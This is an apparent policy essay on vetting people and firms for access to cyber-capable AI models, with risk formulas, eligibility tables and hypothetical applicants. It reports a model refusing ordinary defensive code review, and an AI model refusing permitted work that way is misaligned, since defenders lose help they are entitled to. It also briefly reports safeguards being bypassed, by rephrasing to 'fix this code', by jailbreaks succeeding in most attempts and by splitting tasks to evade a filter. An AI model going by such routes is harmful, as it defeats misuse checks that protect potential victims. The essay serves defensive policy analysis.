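The developer should record its original rating and never edit it. Otherwise a reviewer who already knows that a firm turned out badly will find warning signs in its application that nobody noticed at the time.

Even with honest reporting, developers will have too few cases to measure precisely how well the checks work. If a developer approves 3,000 users and finds no misuse, it can be 95% confident only that the rate of misuse it can detect is below about 0.1%, which is the rate in the invented program before any check. If a check flagged 12 of 20 known misusers, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Anthropic and OpenAI would learn much faster if they pooled their records, with names removed, through an outside body they both trusted.

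Developers could also run a small experiment by approving a random half of borderline applications for defensive access and monitoring those users more closely than usual. After a year, they would know how the people they normally refuse behave, which no clearance agency or bank can easily find out. The risk would be small because defensive access adds little to what a general model already allows. The same experiment would be reckless for exploit development, so developers would have to rely on the records of people they had chosen to admit.

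## An adapted set of criteria for individuals and organizations

Most checks on applicants predict misuse poorly, so a developer can't wait until it is sure an applicant is safe. It has to decide how much risk to accept based on what the applicant wants to do with the model.

### How much risk to accept

Let p be the chance that an applicant would misuse access, B the benefit of giving access to a legitimate user, and H the harm that a misuser would add. Admitting the applicant brings an expected benefit of (1 − p) × B and an expected harm of p × H. The benefit is larger when

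p < B ÷ (B + H)

Both B and H measure only what access adds, because defenders can already repair a lot of code with a general model and criminals can already attack hospitals without one.

The figures below are invented, and the three levels correspond roughly to Anthropic's Defense, Red Team and Specialized tiers.

| Access | B | H | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | $20,000 | $200,000 | 9.1% |
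| Offensive | $50,000 | $20 million | 0.25% |
| Critical systems | $500,000 | $2 billion | 0.025% |

The acceptable risk falls because the possible harm grows much faster than the benefit. In the hypothetical program with 20,000 applicants, the risk was 0.6% among flagged applicants and 0.044% among the rest. With these thresholds, the developer should give defensive access to both groups but offensive access only to unflagged applicants. Neither group qualifies for critical systems without more evidence. The check can't change any decision about defensive access, so the developer shouldn't run it for that access.

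Reviewers can't tell a 0.2% risk from a 0.3% risk, so the developer should write down its assumptions about B and H, use the rule to design its tiers, and ask reviewers only to judge the evidence. The rule also shows that a restriction on use can be more useful than another background check. If limiting a tester to registered targets cuts H from $20 million to $5 million, the acceptable risk rises to about 1%, and an applicant with a 0.6% risk qualifies.

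H also shrinks when attackers can get similar capability elsewhere. If an open-weight model could do nine-tenths of the damage, H for offensive access would fall to $2 million and the acceptable risk would rise to 2.4%. But defenders can download that model too. If B also falls by nine-tenths, the threshold stays at 0.25%, although each mistake now costs a tenth as much. In practice, H probably falls further than B, because a hospital may lack the staff to run its own model or have a policy against Chinese ones, and neither problem would stop a capable criminal group.

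Risk also grows with the number of users. If each tester has a 0.05% chance of misusing access, a team of four has a 0.2% chance of including someone who misuses it, and a team of 40 has a 2% chance. If only four people do the work, the other 36 accounts add risk with almost no benefit.

### From requirements to conditions

A reviewer would work through an application in this order:

1. **Fixed requirements.** The applicant passes or fails each one, and strength elsewhere can't make up for a failure.
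2. **Judgment.** The reviewer weighs the applicant's record, purpose and need for access together, including any mitigating conditions, as clearance adjudicators do under the whole-person concept.
3. **Conditions on use.** Before refusing a doubtful applicant, the reviewer looks for restrictions that would bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

Nationality, relatives abroad, ordinary debt, drug use and health are not criteria at any level. Each level includes the requirements and grounds for refusal of the levels listed above it in its table.

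**Individuals**

| Access | Requirements and accepted evidence | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Government ID with a live selfie; phishing-resistant login; short description of the work and who directs it | Unconfirmed identity; confirmed sanctions match; earlier ban for attacks; work for someone the developer would refuse; a deliberate false answer |
| Offensive | Criminal-record certificate, which an outside company checks for relevant offenses; published research or a bug bounty platform's reference; public bounty rules or the owner's confirmation for each live target; statement of who pays for and receives the findings | Recent conviction for intrusion, fraud or extortion without strong mitigation; serious breach of bounty rules; exploit sales to unnamed buyers |
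| Critical systems | Membership of an approved organization's named team | Applying alone |

**Organizations**

| Access | Requirements and accepted evidence | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Entry in an official register; proof that the signer may act for the organization; names of the people who control it; phishing-resistant logins | Unconfirmed registration; control by someone the developer would refuse; a deliberate false answer |
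| Offensive | Share register, shareholder agreements and main lenders, except for listed companies; evidence of competence, as Anthropic already requires; named users on managed devices; background checks, with proof for a random sample; confirmed permission for each live target | Owners the developer cannot trace; missing permission; invented background checks; exploit sales to unnamed buyers |
| Critical systems | Written request from the system's operator; approval from two managers who don't report to each other; background-check results directly from the screening company; test equipment separate from live service | Any serious doubt that the applicant cannot resolve |

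The last ground for refusal copies the clearance system's rule on doubt. Individuals can't get critical-systems access on their own because nobody would be there to notice a mistake or a crime. Someone like Dana, the hypothetical bug bounty hunter with an old conviction, could still get offensive access for targets that permit testing.

Every approval should expire within a year or, if it was granted for a specific test, on the last day of that test. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends time limits and the least access a job needs for outside evaluators who test models for developers. A penetration tester's login is just as dangerous if it still works after the job ends. An exploit against widely used software can harm people other than the owner who permitted the test, so the model's user should keep it on managed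 devices and report the flaw to the software's maker by a fixed date.

Strict security requirements can shut out the defenders who most need help. A small water utility may have no managed devices, but waiving the requirement to use them would make its account easier to steal. A better approach is differential access, which shapes access so that defenders gain more than attackers. The developer promotes low-risk tools widely, restricts riskier ones to defenders who can secure them, and lets a few trusted operators use the most dangerous ones on other people's behalf. The utility could hire an approved firm to test its systems and receive only the findings.

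### A testing firm with a foreign parent

Northgate, a hypothetical testing firm in Denver, has eight employees and wants offensive access for four of them. Its founder owns 30% of the firm and a software company in Singapore owns the rest. Northgate passes the checks on registration, logins, devices and staff.

Asking about lenders reveals that the parent owes $12 million to a bank owned by a government the developer would refuse. The loan agreement lets the bank appoint one of the parent's five directors. A reviewer who checked only shares would find nothing wrong.

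One director can't give Northgate orders, so the firm doesn't fail the requirement on control, but the parent's debt still counts against it. In its favor, Northgate has been in business for six years, its clients confirm its work and it sells no exploits. Suppose the reviewer puts its risk at about 0.6%, clearly higher than an ordinary firm's. That is too high for unrestricted offensive access.

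The reviewer therefore proposes conditions. Only the four named testers may use the model, and only on systems whose owners have confirmed the test. The parent gets no logins, outputs or client reports, and Northgate must report any change to the loan or the parent's board within five days. Software can enforce the first two conditions fairly well, but the others depend mostly on Northgate's honesty.

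If these limits reduce H to $5 million, Northgate qualifies. The developer still refuses to let it build exploits for widely used software, because registering targets would do little to contain those exploits. If the bank could appoint three of the five directors, the developer would refuse Northgate at every level. The developer does not consider Singapore in either decision.

### A hospital group's red team

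A hypothetical nonprofit runs six hospitals and has five in-house testers. It has no owners, so it names its chief executive and board instead. It holds a current security certificate, and its head of security approves every test in advance. One tester has a conviction for breaking into a computer system at 19, twelve years ago. The reviewer reads the court record and the tester's work history and accepts him.

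Hospitals have a lot to gain from access. OpenAI's August open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, lists them among the services at risk as attacks using AI spread. If B is $500,000 for this team and H is still $20 million, the acceptable risk rises from 0.25% to 2.4%. The developer can therefore tolerate more doubt about the hospital group than about Northgate.

That tolerance doesn't extend to the fixed requirements, and the group fails one of them because two testers work on their own laptops. The developer gives the team defensive access immediately and offensive access once the group has issued managed laptops. The team can then test the hospitals' network, but not the patient-record system, which an outside company runs on its own servers. That company has to confirm its permission separately.

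The team also wants to test infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients and count as critical systems. The group leases the pumps, so the leasing company has to agree. The head of security and the medical director approve the test, and the screening company sends the testers' background-check results to the developer. The developer grants access for 30 days, limited to one spare pump with no connection to patients or the hospital network.

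### Who should decide

RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what people who are denied access can do about it. At present the developer mostly decides, for good reasons. It knows what each new model can do, sees how approved users behave and can cut them off between requests. It can also change its criteria when a new model arrives two months later, which a regulator would struggle to do.

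Four employees of the American cable company Comcast argue against this in an article for Aspen Digital. They write that no single developer knows all the technology that phone networks, power grids and banks depend on, so its choices may leave whole sectors unprotected. A company that is left out can't tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or relationships, and competitors that were given access gain an advantage. The employees also worry that developers may release capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them.

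The four base their proposal on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Companies once treated researchers who reported flaws as attackers, and some researchers published flaws before anyone could fix them. Shared rules gave companies time to make repairs and gave researchers some protection. For AI models, the four want public rules on eligibility, participants' duties, the order of access, coordination and enforcement, without a licensing regime. They suggest that existing bodies where government and industry meet could organize this.

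Public rules would clearly help, but the proposed eligibility test is incomplete. It favors organizations whose disruption would harm the country, or whose technology makes useful findings likely. These criteria measure B but provide little information about p. The test would also favor Comcast, which runs a large communications network, over an independent researcher.

A government list, by contrast, can draw on secret intelligence. An intelligence agency may be the only body that knows a respectable testing firm is a front for a hostile state, and it may be unable to share the evidence. The government also earns nothing from approving a customer, and it can act under published rules. RUSI contrasts the EU's AI Office, whose powers to examine models come from a public statute, with the American executive order, which relies on a classified threshold. That comparison concerns governments'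 own access to models, but a list of users could also use either open or secret criteria.

The American record is discouraging, though. The June directive excluded foreign nationals without individual review, and the administration has revoked critics' security clearances without a hearing. An American list would also leave a French hospital dependent on a foreign government that has no obligation to it.

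An independent accreditor could check each applicant once on behalf of all developers. It could keep the names of a testing firm's clients confidential and apply the same standard to large and small customers. RUSI adds that a common standard would make political pressure easier to resist, because without one each developer has to negotiate with governments alone. Hurel and colleagues, with support from Google, drew on work with 39 experts to propose common access tiers for outside evaluators. Nobody has built an equivalent for defenders. But an accreditor wouldn't see what users do with the model, and one mistake could give the same attacker access to every developer's model.

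The best arrangement probably divides the work among four parties. An accreditor would verify facts, such as ownership, staff checks and permission from a target's owner. The developer would decide on access using published criteria, monitor the user and be accountable for the result. The government could object to particular applicants for critical-systems access, and an independent reviewer would examine those objections if the applicant appealed.

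### When the gatekeeper sells the model

A developer that decides who gets access has conflicts of interest to manage. It has a financial reason to approve a bank that spends $2 million a year and to refuse a freelancer who may cost more to check than she pays. It may also compete with its applicants. Some testing firms sell much the same service as Anthropic's Claude Security, so refusing them could protect Anthropic's sales even if no reviewer intended it.

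A developer's relationship with the government creates another conflict of interest. RUSI notes that official status as a trusted partner may be commercially valuable to a developer. A company that hopes for government contracts may be slow to challenge an official's objection to a customer.

Developers should keep sales staff out of access decisions and hide applicants' spending from reviewers. An outside auditor could reassess a random sample of applications without seeing the original decisions, then publish whether large customers or competitors were treated differently on similar evidence. The accreditor also needs protection from commercial pressure. If it earned a fee for each approval, it would have much the same incentive as USIS, the background-check contractor that was paid just as much when it skipped its reviews. Developers could instead fund the accreditor with a fixed share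 of their revenue from cyber-capable models.

### If attackers can download a similar model

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models have already caught up enough to settle the question. He interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can now limit these capabilities to well-meaning users.

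Open-weight models are currently about four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that range in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The most recent test is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, and the model matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

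Attempts to make open models less dangerous haven't closed off this route. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing Kimi's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), yet the model still matched Mythos 5. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of earlier open models.

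Cost is no obstacle either. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the older Claude models it resembled. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 studied repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model built an attack that could read a visitor's files as soon as a page loaded. It needed Mozilla's repair as a starting point, so the result is weaker evidence of an ability to find unknown flaws.

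Uren is therefore right about older capabilities, because vetting people for something anyone can download adds little safety and delays defenders. But a few months can be valuable at the frontier. Partners in Project Glasswing had months to find flaws before open models caught up with Mythos Preview. That head start is useful only if somebody fixes the flaws and the fixes reach users, and the Firefox experiment shows that this can take too long.

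A developer should test new open-weight models as they appear and lower H for any permission whose capabilities they match. It could then move that permission to a lower tier or stop requiring an application for it. Vetting would then apply only to capabilities that the developer's newest models have and open-weight models lack.

### Shutting out defenders

On June 14, two days after the Commerce Department's directive against foreign nationals, more than 100 security leaders asked the government to withdraw it. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, led the open letter. SC Media reports that it was addressed to the commerce secretary and the national cyber director. The signatories included people from Adobe and Nvidia, according to *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

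The dispute began with a minor discovery by Amazon researchers. Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues, but it revealed the flaws when they asked it to "fix this code" (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). The letter complained that the government had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

The letter also argued that the Mythos models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that China's models were only months behind. That weakens both the case for the ban and the claim that it caused harm, because losing Anthropic's models hurts defenders less if they can use others for the same work. The letter is the opinion of experienced people and does not measure how many attacks the ban allowed.

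The signatories objected to a ban that ignored who the users were. They asked for an open, scientific and transparent process for assessing risks, which is compatible with vetting. Stamos told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that only the restricted Mythos versions could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous chain of attacks. A developer can respect both points by making defensive access easy to get and reserving slow reviews for offensive work.

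### Limiting uses instead of judging people

A limit on what the model does applies to everyone, including a trusted manager who decides to sell exploits after years of good conduct. The evidence on background checks gives developers good reason to prefer such limits. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that the company trained to stay within the scope a researcher sets, so that a tester who names one server doesn't attack neighboring ones.

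This helps most when an honest tester's model goes too far. It helps much less when the tester is lying, because the model may stay within the limits it was given while attacking somebody else's server. Someone has to check that the server's owner agreed to the test. A user can also hide the purpose of a job by splitting it into parts, as the testers of Fable's filter did. OpenAI combines training with misuse detection and restricts the model to approved defenders.

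Personal history predicts too little to count for much, as the objection says, but the objection is wrong about identity, control and permission, because those facts make the limits enforceable. A developer without enough reviewers should cut back its questions about old convictions before it stops confirming who owns the systems under test.
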